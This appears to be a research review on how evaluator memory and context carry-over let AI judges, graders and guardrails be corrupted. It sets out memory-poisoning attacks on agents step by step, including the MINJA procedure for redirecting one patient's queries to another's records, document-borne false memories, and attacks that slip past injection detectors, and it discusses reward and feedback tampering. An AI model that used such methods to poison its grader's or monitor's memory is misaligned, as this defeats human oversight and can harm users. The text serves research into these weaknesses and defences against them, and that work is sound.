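# Persistent memory and context carry-over as ways to corrupt AI evaluators

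## Evaluators that remember, and how corrupting one differs from fooling one

AI systems now do much of the work of checking other AI systems. For example, one model might score another's answers, or watch an agent (a model that acts through software tools) edit a company's code. An *evaluator* is any AI system that people use to assess another system's output. A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs. A *grader* is an evaluator whose score counts as a result in a test or in training. A *monitor* watches an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. One model can fill all of these roles.

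According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), developers use evaluators' verdicts to compare models, supply the reward in reinforcement learning and filter synthetic training data. Reinforcement learning shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever earned a high score, so a grader that keeps rewarding the wrong behaviour trains the model to produce more of it.

An *episode* is the evaluator's handling of one case, from receiving it to giving a verdict. If every episode starts afresh, a mistake in one can't affect the next. But some evaluators carry information between episodes by working through a long conversation, looking up past cases, or keeping notes, so material in one case can influence the verdict on another.

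### Context, memory and injection

*Context windows*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the context window as a model's "working memory", all the text it can refer to when it generates a response. Earlier turns of a conversation stay in the window, which on the newest Claude models holds up to a million tokens (word fragments), enough for several long novels. If an operator has a model grade fifty essays in one conversation, the first forty-nine essays and their marks are still in the window when it grades the fiftieth.

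When a conversation ends, the text in the context window is lost unless a *memory store* outside the model has kept it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple version, a directory of files that the model can create, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. Retrieval picks some of the stored records and places them back in the context window, and a record that is never retrieved has no effect. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's memory as three parts: the store, a write function that turns context into stored records, and a retrieval function that maps a query to some of those records.

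*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. David C explains that a database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from material to examine. This is a particular problem for evaluators, because their job is to read text from the party they are judging.

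### The definitions, and an essay grader

Write V for the evaluator, x for a case and m for the *evaluator state*, which is everything the evaluator carries from one episode into the next apart from its fixed weights and instructions. The starting state is m₀. It may be an empty notes file, or a set of examples that the operator has approved. A *stateless evaluator* meets every case in that condition:

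v = V(x, m₀)

A *stateful evaluator* returns a verdict that can depend on what came before, and then updates its state:

v = V(x, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, x, v)

In a running conversation, the update U just appends the case and the verdict. With a notes file, U includes the model's choice of what to write down. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use nearly the same notation for agents that carry out tasks. Memory starts empty, each session updates it, and the next session retrieves from the updated memory. The survey by You and colleagues also has an updating state, but that state accumulates evidence on a single case until the verdict. A judge that takes notes during a case but discards them afterwards is therefore still stateless in the sense that matters here.

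The *carry-over effect* on a later item y is the difference that the accumulated state makes:

carry-over(y) = E[V(y, mₜ)] − E[V(y, m₀)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs. An average is needed because language models sample their answers, and some items are *borderline cases*, on which the verdict varies even when the evaluator starts from the same state each time. One pass and one fail on such an item do not prove that there was carry-over. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average is the pass rate, and the carry-over effect is a difference in pass rates.

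Suppose a university has a language model grade essays, with students standing in for AI systems. The rubric fails any essay that gives figures without a source. The grader keeps notes, blank on the first morning, to help it grade several hundred essays consistently. One student reports a survey of their own street and explains that there is no publication to cite. The grader accepts this and writes in its notes that uncited data are acceptable, without recording the circumstances. That afternoon, another student hands in an essay full of national unemployment figures with no sources. The grader has the note in its context and passes the essay.

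The second essay would not look suspicious to an inspector, because it has no hidden text or other trick, only missing references and a generous mark. The operator can expose the effect of the notes by grading the essay again with empty notes. Suppose the grader passes it in 9 of 10 runs with the notes and in 2 of 10 without them (the numbers are invented). The carry-over effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, or 70 percentage points. Since the essay, the rubric and the model stayed the same, only the notes or chance could explain the difference. The rerun identifies the line responsible only if the notes contain a single line. If they contain four hundred, the operator has to remove lines and grade again to find the bad one, and may still miss it because later notes may have copied it.

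Earlier verdicts in a conversation can shift an evaluator's later ones even without an attacker. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 language models on the same items in a clean conversation and after a run of earlier verdicts, ten times in each condition. The history shifted the rate of "no" answers by about five percentage points on average.

### Fooling and corrupting

Let s(x) be the correct verdict on a case x under the evaluator's standard. A case x *fools* the evaluator if the evaluator, in its starting state, gives x a verdict other than s(x). It *corrupts* the evaluator if it changes the evaluator's state in a way that moves the verdict on a later case y away from s(y).

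Fooling an evaluator is easy to demonstrate. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to each of 100 Estonian ninth-grade exam essays, telling the grader to award full marks. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2. This was a small side experiment on one model, GPT-4.1, with a prompt that had no protection against injection. But Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested graders built on five models, some of them newer, and also found them highly vulnerable. In both set-ups the grader scored each answer on its own, so cheating raised one student's mark without changing the next student's.

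*Memory poisoning* means causing false or harmful records to be stored so that they affect later episodes. Dash and colleagues point out that it needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the context every time it is to have an effect. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates where a user prefers to send invoices. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and leak all the later ones. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), on apps that share a data store within a ChatGPT session, draws a comparison with internet security. Computers look up the network addresses of websites and keep recent answers in a cache. A forged reply to one lookup misleads one visitor, but a forged entry in the cache misleads everyone who asks until somebody clears it.

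A case can fool an evaluator, corrupt it, or do both. Operators have most reason to worry about a case that corrupts the evaluator without fooling it. Even if the evaluator had correctly failed the street-survey essay for bad structure, the essay's note would still have been in the file that afternoon. An audit that checked only whether each verdict was reasonable for an evaluator starting fresh would then have cleared the essay that caused the trouble.

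Earlier work in reinforcement learning draws a similar distinction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds the term feedback tampering for an agent that influences how its reward function is trained or updated, which is fairly close to what a misleading note does to a grader. The 2018 paper argues that a better reward model can in principle fix gaming, while tampering may require protecting the system around the model. Likewise, a more discerning judge is harder to fool, but judging essay x well does little for its grading of essay y if its context contains a false note from last week that it treats as established practice.

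### Hard cases

The sentence that Karjus and colleagues added to the essays only fools a grader that reads each essay in a fresh context, because it raises one mark and then disappears. The same sentence may corrupt the grader if the essay stays in a running conversation or the grader copies the sentence into its notes. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as cross-session stored prompt injection only if its influence persists, enters a later context and changes behaviour there. By that standard, a sentence in the notes hasn't corrupted the grader until it changes a later verdict. The stored version may be a summary that shares no wording with the original.

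Their definition also requires the influence to cross from one session into another, which is the wrong boundary for evaluators. An evaluator can judge fifty episodes by fifty different authors in one conversation. Text from one episode can therefore influence how it judges every later one, even if the text never outlives the conversation and so counts as session-bound under their scheme.

Now suppose the state contains something true. A teacher overrules the grader on how to treat translated sources, the correction goes into the notes, and later essays get better verdicts because of it. The carry-over effect is large and welcome. It can be just as large when the record is false. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave a model a disputed refund request together with three *precedents*, past cases shown to it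 as guidance. With the precedents marked as denials, the model approved the request in none of six tries. With the same precedents marked as approvals, it approved in all six. The size of a shift therefore cannot tell anyone whether it was a lesson or a corruption. For that, one has to bring in the standard. The state has corrupted the verdict on y if

|E[V(y, mₜ)] − s(y)| > |E[V(y, m₀)] − s(y)|

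that is, if the verdict with accumulated state lies further from the right answer than the verdict without it. If it lies nearer, the state has corrected the evaluator.

Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison for another effect. With the recorded decisions removed, the model approved a request less often after seeing precedents whose facts supported approval than after seeing precedents whose facts supported denial. This was not simply a correction, in which the stronger cases exposed a real weakness in the request. A correction should have lowered approval mainly for requests that people would deny, but across 40 requests judged by three human annotators, approval fell by about 25 points where the annotators favoured approval and 23 where they favoured denial. With only 40 requests, however, the comparison could have missed a fair-sized difference.

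Drift over a long batch is harder to classify as corrupting or fooling the evaluator. Temkit found that even a balanced history, half "yes" and half "no", pushed models towards "no". Nobody planted this bias, and no single case caused it. Whether such drift is harmless depends on how the operator uses the verdicts. A uniform shift leaves a ranking in the same order, but if there is a pass mark, an essay near it could fail because it came late in the batch. The shift in Temkit's data was not uniform, however, and items on which a model was already unsure moved about twice as much as the rest. This is best described as a carry-over effect with no attacker, which becomes corruption wherever it moves verdicts away from the standard.

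All this depends heavily on s, which can be hard to pin down. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people who graded model outputs revised their criteria as they went, adding new ones when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreting existing ones to fit. A later verdict that differs from an earlier one may therefore be the better verdict. Some participants also gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades. This is a carry-over effect in people, and a mistake by their own judgment.

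The standard therefore has to come from outside the evaluator's state, such as from a written rubric, a human consensus or a known answer. If the notes could rewrite the rubric, the grader that passes unsourced essays would be applying its standard perfectly, and we couldn't call it corrupted. The literature on reward has a similar ambiguity. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses "gaming" for models that manipulate the users who rate them, but acknowledges that the mathematics would also allow calling this tampering. Some standards do refer to history. For example, an insurer may want similar claims treated alike, in which case s(y) should depend on past decisions. A false record of those decisions can still corrupt the evaluator.

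### The argument in five premises

The argument that memory is a way to corrupt AI evaluators, and one that could open up without anyone planning it, has five premises:

1. Some evaluators carry state from one episode to the next.
2. The material they evaluate can write to that state, if only by shaping what the evaluator records.
3. What it writes survives until a later episode, and the evaluator reads it back.
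4. What the evaluator reads back moves its verdicts.
5. Optimisation for good verdicts selects for outputs that make such writes.

The first four premises form a chain, and an operator can break it at any link. A grader that returns to m₀ after every essay fails the first premise, so the others don't apply. The second, third and fourth resemble the conditions that Xie and colleagues tested. They gave an agent an adversarial request, ended the session, discarded the conversation, and then sent a clean request to a new session that shared only the stored files and records. However, their agents handled shopping, travel and finance, while a judge usually returns a score under a rubric and may have no tool for writing anything. Success against a shopping agent is therefore a reason to test judges, but it doesn't yet show that the attack works on them. Direct evidence on judges already exists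 for the fourth premise, from Temkit among others, but it comes from ordinary histories, not planted ones.

The first four premises give someone who wants to corrupt an evaluator a way to do it. Under the fifth, corruption would happen without anyone wanting it, because training or selection favours whatever earns good verdicts, and some of what earns them works through the evaluator's memory. For that to happen, the benefit has to reach the writer. The student with the street survey gained nothing from the note that helped a stranger that afternoon, so no amount of selection on that student's marks would have encouraged more such notes. Selection could have encouraged them if one author had written both essays, which is the ordinary situation when a single model in training produces everything its grader reads.

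## Which AI evaluators keep state, and what they gain from it

Some evaluators carry state between episodes, though fewer than one might expect. The state may be a running conversation, a memory store of past cases, or a judging prompt that the model itself rewrites.

Evaluators also differ in what makes them record something. In their survey of agentic judges, which gather evidence or run checks before giving a verdict, You and colleagues describe three triggers. Some judges add to memory after every step, such as a search or a round of debate. Others filter or summarise the older parts of their memory when the text they are working from gets too long. A few wait for a notable outcome, such as a failed case or a critique that worked. An outcome trigger keeps most material out of memory, but whoever writes a case can affect whether it is recorded by making it stand out.

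Most judges in the survey by You and colleagues keep only a short buffer within one run. TALE, a fact-checking judge, accumulates search queries, evidence summaries and its own reflections while reaching a verdict. A judge that discards such a buffer after each case is still stateless. Few judges reuse experience across cases. FACT-AUDIT does so by collecting cases that went badly and using them to revise the scenarios it tests. Another judge, which critiques answers about tables, adds to a tree of critique templates after successful refinements. You and colleagues contrast this with general-purpose agents, whose developers widely treat reusable experience as central to performance. They also present the memory of one early judge as a warning, since tests suggested that it helped little and may have spread errors.

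The survey leaves out simpler judges that only score the text they receive. These also become stateful if an operator runs a batch of cases through one conversation, where earlier verdicts can bias later ones.

### A judge that rewrites its own instructions

Most judges use the same prompt for every case. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, gave a judge a *meta-prompt* instead, a set of instructions for writing judging prompts, and had the judge revise it as it worked. They call the method Learning While Evaluating. Each case x consists of a picture, a question about it and two answers, and the judge has to pick the better answer. With M for the meta-prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

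1. From M and x, the model writes a prompt P, with criteria and steps for this particular case.
2. Using P, the model compares the two answers and gives a verdict y.
3. With M, P, x and y in its context, the model writes feedback on its own work, including a score and a list of tips.
4. After four cases, the model works the four pieces of feedback into M and uses the new version for the next four.

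A single model does all of this without being told which answers were right. One revision, for example, added instructions to penalise overstatements and omissions and to weigh how much they matter.

Rewriting after every batch takes a lot of compute, so the paper also tests a selective version. The judge first compares each pair of answers twice with an ordinary fixed prompt, swapping their order the second time. If the verdicts agree, the judge keeps that verdict and leaves the meta-prompt unchanged. Only the pairs on which the verdict changed go through the four steps.

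The table gives GPT-4.1's results, in per cent, on two benchmarks, VL-RewardBench (VL) and Multimodal RewardBench (MM). Consistency is the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. Pair accuracy is the share in which the verdict is right in both orders. Cost is the amount of input and output text, relative to the fixed prompt.

| Judge | VL accuracy | VL consistency | VL pair accuracy | MM accuracy | MM consistency | MM pair accuracy | Cost |
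|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 1.0× |
| Case-specific prompts, M never revised | 66.1 | 72.7 | 52.9 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 74.2 | 2.5× |
| Learning While Evaluating | 74.5 | 80.5 | 64.6 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 72.7 | 10.9× |
| Selective version | 67.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 83.6 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 3.9× |

The selective version does well, but part of its consistency follows from its design. It doesn't change any case that was already consistent under the fixed prompt, so it could hardly have scored below 80.1% on the first benchmark. It made about 70% of the remaining cases consistent on that benchmark and 61% on the other. The pair accuracies are better evidence, because a judge can't raise them by being consistently wrong.

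Comparing the second and third rows shows what carrying experience forward adds to case-specific prompts. Revising M raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the first benchmark but lowered it by 1.6 on the second, where the full method did worse than the plain fixed prompt on all three measures. So memory doesn't always help a judge, and it seems to help most on hard cases. On the pairs where the fixed prompt produced contradictory judgments, the selective version still did better than both the fixed prompt and the unrevised meta-prompt.

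With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the selective version gained only 1.4 and 0.7 points of accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 47.3% to 70.3% on the first benchmark and from 54.0% to 82.3% on the second, at 15 times the cost. But its starting score on the first benchmark was worse than chance for a two-way choice, so its prompt probably had a problem, and much of the gain may come from replacing that prompt rather than from experience.

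The answers under evaluation can influence the meta-prompt, since the model has them in its context when it writes the feedback. The resulting tips are not checked by a person or against an answer key. In the selective version, the answers also affect whether a rewrite happens, because the trigger is a pair that gets different verdicts in different orders. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that this trigger misses cases where the judge is wrong in both orders.

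### A judge that looks up past cases

In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a judge with a memory store. The judge reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Before judging starts, the model tags every record in a dataset with its scenario, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour. A clustering algorithm groups similar records, and the system picks the one nearest the centre of each group, which gave 24 of the 564 records in the R-Judge benchmark. The model then receives each selected record with its correct label and writes reasoning that leads to that label. When a new record comes in, the system finds the eight stored records with the most similar content, ranks them by their tags, and shows the judge the top three with their reasoning.

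This raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on R-Judge from 81.2% to 96.1%. Human experts averaged 95.7% on a sample of 50 of the records. On a new security benchmark from the same paper, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 93.2%, and all ten models tested improved. The gain depended heavily on which cases the judge saw. With three stored cases chosen at random, accuracy on R-Judge was only 82.8%, and with all 24 in the prompt at once it fell to 72.0%, well below the judge's accuracy with no memory.

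Human annotators supplied the labels for the stored cases, and the judge model supplied the reasoning. The procedure doesn't have a person check that reasoning before it is stored. When Luo and colleagues reversed 6 of the 24 labels, accuracy dropped to 83.3%, and when they reversed half, the judge did worse overall than it did without memory.

The stored records contain text that agents produced, so an evaluated system's words can get into the memory, but only while the operator is building it. The store doesn't change during judging, so the judge has the same 24 cases to draw on for the five-hundredth record as for the first. By the earlier definitions, AgentAuditor as tested is a stateless evaluator whose starting state m₀ already contains relevant cases. It would become stateful if the operator let it add cases as it worked. The paper's results show how much relevant past cases can help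 a judge, but not whether adding new ones during use helps. The paper suggests a dynamic memory as future work.

### Monitors that learn on the job

Continued learning is more useful for monitors than for most judges, because attackers change their methods and acceptable behaviour varies between workplaces. Much of the work is on *guardrails*, which are monitors that allow or refuse a request or an action.

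*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025; a different team from AgentAuditor's) describes a guardrail that updates its memory after every case. The memory holds safety checks, such as whether moving a file would overwrite another one. When an agent proposes an action, the system rephrases it in plain language and as a command, then uses the result to look up checks for similar actions. One copy of the model revises those checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones. A second copy carries out the checks, deletes any that look redundant, wrong or too strict, and saves the rest. The monitored agent's text therefore determines which memory entry the guardrail opens, and it is in the model's context while the guardrail rewrites that entry. The system shows the model only the plain-language version of the stored actions it retrieves, so that command details don't interfere, but no person approves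 the changes. Of the monitors in this section, this one fits the first two premises most closely.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) builds a guardrail's memory from users' reports of mistakes rather than directly from the cases it judges. The guardrail runs on a small model that never changes. A larger model turns each day's reports into general policies, for instance that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. Where similar cases have different correct labels, the system also writes narrower rules for each label.

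The guardrail uses a general policy only after enough reports support it. The system models the policy's reliability as a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, where s is the number of reports that support the policy and c is the number that contradict it. This distribution is centred near the observed success rate and narrows as reports come in. The guardrail receives the policy only if the distribution's 5th percentile is at least 0.55, which takes five supporting reports when none contradict it. With the success rate alone, a policy would score 100% after a single supporting report.

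Kim and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, feeding the guardrail a stream of cases over five to ten simulated days and telling it only about its mistakes. On cases the guardrail hadn't seen, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms, rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When they reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, it reached 0.917. The same reversals lowered the score of a simpler memory, which used every policy as soon as it was written, from 0.936 to 0.857. The evaluated text can influence a policy only through a reported mistake, so a user has to object first. But the five reports needed to meet the threshold don't have to come from different people, and they can all arrive in one day's batch.

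*Membrane* (2026) addresses a different weakness of guardrail memory, which is that storing only attacks can make a guardrail more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. It therefore stores each attack pattern with a harmless counterpart, and creates, updates and deletes these pairs with experience. Each pair is derived from an attacker's query, so attack text contributes to this memory by design.

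A guardrail can also learn from live traffic by updating its model's weights instead of keeping a memory. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at the security company Sangfor. Staff confirm each new kind of failure from traffic, customer reports or their own testing. The system then generates about 4,000 training examples from the confirmed failures and retrains the model. Dealing with a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and in two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Between retrainings, the same model judges every case. Ming and colleagues argue that a memory can only store attacks that have already occurred and that it handles variants poorly. Their system has run in production since April 2026, whereas the results for LiSA come from a simulation.

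### Rubrics that follow the model in training

In training, an evaluated model's text can reach the grader's standard itself. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write long research answers with citations. Their grader marks each answer y to a question x against a list of criteria written for that question. Each criterion rₖ has a weight wₖ, which is negative for bad behaviour, and a judge J gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1:

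S(x, y) = Σ wₖ J(rₖ, y) / Σ⁺ wₖ

Σ⁺ sums only the positive weights. Before training, a model searches the web and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in place throughout. At each training step, it then reads several answers from the model in training, along with the searches behind them, and writes more criteria. Some reward useful information that the existing criteria missed, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. The system discards any criterion on which all the answers got the same mark and keeps those with the widest spread of marks, up to a fixed number.

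Without these *evolving rubrics*, average performance was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. That benefit is modest compared with the nearly 12 points that the whole reinforcement-learning stage added across four benchmarks. But models under optimisation pressure tend to find new tricks, and a fixed rubric can't penalise tricks that its writers didn't anticipate.

The new criteria are used to score the same answers that prompted them, and those that survive stay on that question's list. The model that writes the answers also receives the later marks, so a criterion that wrongly favoured its style would raise those marks. The damage is limited because the original criteria remain and a criterion for one question doesn't affect the marks on another. The spread test helps less, because it only checks whether a criterion separates the answers, which a bad criterion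 can also do. For an outside check, Shao and colleagues used benchmarks with rubrics that people had written or verified, and found that a higher training score didn't necessarily mean a higher benchmark score.

### The case for memory

Operators can rarely write down their whole standard in advance. A bank and a hospital may disagree about which records an assistant can share, and their staff may not know their own view until a difficult case comes up. An evaluator that stores past decisions can use them to fill gaps in its instructions and to treat similar cases the same way. *AgentAuditor* offers some evidence for this. Its benchmark includes two versions of the same records, one with the ambiguous cases labelled strictly and the other leniently. Without memory, Gemini scored 68.0% on the strict version and 82.6% on the lenient one. With stored cases from the matching version, it scored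 91.3% and 91.4%. Gemini picked up each standard from examples, without anyone rewriting its prompt. The evidence for consistency is still indirect, since the experiment didn't test whether pairs of similar cases got similar verdicts.

Memory nearly always takes more computation per case than a fixed prompt, but it can take less than some alternatives. Selective Learning While Evaluating was more accurate than a majority vote of five verdicts on both benchmarks and used less text (3.9 times as much as the fixed prompt, compared with 5.0 times for the vote). With LiSA, a small model achieved a better trade-off between score and response time than larger models without memory.

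Memory has a less clear advantage over retraining. AgentAuditor built its memory store for R-Judge from 24 labelled records, which took 0.13 hours on one graphics processor with a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning that model for the job took 4,000 labelled records and 16 hours, but the fine-tuned version was more accurate (81.4% against 75.3%) and ran more than three times as fast. On those figures, it would make up for its training time after judging about 10,400 records. Memory therefore looks better suited to tasks where labels are scarce or the standard keeps changing than to a large, stable workload.

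The benefits of memory matter more to the argument about corruption if they depend on updating the memory during use. *AGrail* tested this on a benchmark of web agents' actions. With GPT-4o-mini, the guardrail was 67.9% accurate without memory, 70.9% with a memory built beforehand and then frozen, and 84.1% with a memory that kept updating during the test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.1%. For GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, most of the gain came from updates during use. Although nobody was attacking the guardrail, its accuracy with GPT-4o-mini also depended on the order in which it saw the cases. Over three shuffles, accuracy averaged 72.8% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for Claude.

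## How memory poisoning works against AI agents

The judges and guardrails just described faced no attempt to corrupt their memory. Most experiments with an attacker use agents that carry out tasks, such as shopping or looking up patient records. These experiments provide the best evidence for the second and third premises, that outside material can enter an AI system's memory and that the system later reads it back.

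### Four stages

A poisoned record has to get through four stages to do any harm:

1. The agent, or the software that manages its memory, writes the record.
2. The record keeps its meaning when the memory system summarises, rewrites or merges entries.
3. The system retrieves the record during a later task.
4. The agent acts on it.

An attack that fails at any stage fails altogether. The success rate is therefore a product, in which each term counts only the attempts that got through the stage before:

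P(success) = P(written) × P(survives) × P(retrieved) × P(acted on)

Even if each stage succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 41% of the time. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stages it covers, and researchers label these rates inconsistently. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the share of attacks that get a record stored, whereas most others use it to mean the share that change later behaviour.

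Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages for six models. In their attack, sleeper memory poisoning, someone hides text in a document that a user later asks an assistant to read. The text gets the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. They then started a new conversation without the document and checked whether the assistant recalled the memory and whether it changed what the assistant did. They counted a memory as written only if it kept the attacker's meaning, so their figure for written memories covers the first two stages.

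With false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs or background, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8%. When the new conversation was on a related topic, the system retrieved 92% of the memories, and 54% of the retrieved ones influenced the replies:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

The attack would work about half the time, even though nearly every write to memory succeeded. In conversations on unrelated topics, the system retrieved only 6% of the memories, and GPT-5.5 used none of them.

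The table gives the percentage rates for all six models on related topics. The "action" memories are meant to change what an agent does with its tools, such as where it uploads files.

| Model | Preference memories: written | Retrieved | Used | Product | Action memories: written | Retrieved | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 39 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 79 |
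| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 50 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 40 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 66 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 67 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 78 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 67 |

Models resist memory poisoning at different stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a memory that would change its actions, but when such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. GPT-5.4 stored almost everything but was the least likely to use a false preference.

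The products are only estimates, because Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test retrieval and use on the memories the attack had written. Instead, they asked the models directly to save the false memories, so that every model had the same number of cases. When a model refused, they used the wording from a more compliant one. They also ran the whole chain from start to finish, and the attack succeeded on related topics in 41% to 74% of cases for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model. The products are close to those ranges, but the one for GPT-5.4 on actions is 79%, at least 13 points too high. Perhaps the memories a model will store under attack are not the ones it is most willing to act on.

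### Routes into memory

An attacker who can't edit the memory store has to get the agent to do the writing. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that ordinary questions can be enough. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that store each question together with the reasoning they produced, and that retrieve the most similar past records as worked examples for a new question. All users share one memory. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

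1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's data are now filed under B.
2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the question with that reasoning.
3. The attacker asks more questions about A, each time with less of the added text. The agent keeps switching to B because it retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example.
4. Eventually the memory holds ordinary-looking questions about A, paired with reasoning that switches to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and copies the switch.

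Across three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the switch appeared in the agent's reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of the victims' later ones. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57% for patient identities to 99% for products in a simulated web shop. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the memory started empty or with four records, other users asked only 30 to 50 questions alongside the attacker's 10 to 15, and two of the three agents stored everything.

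An attacker who never talks to the agent can still plant false memories through the documents and web pages it reads. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to build a single template that would plant any false memory through any document. One model proposed templates, the researchers tested them on sample documents, and a second model explained the failures so that the first could revise. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false preferences when the attack used the resulting template, compared with 4.2% when a simpler attack put the claim in a fake user review. The researchers also reworded the false memories to resemble questions the user might ask later, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve them.

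The rate depends heavily on which component writes to memory. In the results above, the assistant decided what to store. When a separate model managed the memory, it saw the user's request and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply to be stored. The share of false preferences written fell to 75% for GPT-5.5 and from 64% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As memory managers given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the attacker's claim in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%.

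Yang and colleagues studied a third route in *MemoryDojo*, their benchmark of agents working through long series of tasks. They appended malicious text to one tool result, such as an email the agent had opened, and changed nothing afterwards. The agent started each later task with a fresh context window, so the text could influence those tasks only through the agent's memory.

Dash and colleagues classify attacks by what makes the agent write. They distinguish four *write channels*:

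- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
- Its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it to save whatever seems useful, and it judges that the material qualifies.
- It summarises a long session to free up space, and the summary goes into memory.
- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

The instruction dictates what the agent stores in the first channel, but in the others the model makes that choice, so an attacker only has to supply content the model will store. Dash and colleagues tested six classes of attack on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B, with a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. In the table, "followed" is the share of stored records that influenced a later session, and "both" is the product of the two rates. All figures are percentages.

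| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Followed | Both | HERMES: written | Followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| False fact that looks worth saving | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
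| Invented record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Task that becomes a harmful procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

Both agents used the same model, so the large gap between them comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. For most of the attacks, OpenClaw's advantage was larger when reading memory than when writing it.

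The false facts and invented successes contain no command, which makes them hard to filter out. The best of four existing prompt-injection detectors caught 84% of the attacks with obvious signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those without. Of the attack types, invented successes most resemble a false precedent in an evaluator's memory. They worked about a quarter of the time on HERMES and almost never on OpenClaw.

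These rates might not carry over to other models. Also, in the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the agent received the malicious text in a labelled block instead of fetching it with a tool.

### Surviving selection and summaries

MINJA depends on the agent storing its reasoning more or less word for word. Many newer memory systems instead have a model extract the important facts and rewrite them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) reran MINJA with both kinds of memory. The attack succeeded 45% of the time on a personal assistant that stored text verbatim, but only 3% of the time with Mem0, which extracts facts. Extraction tended to drop parts of the planted reasoning or split it into separate entries.

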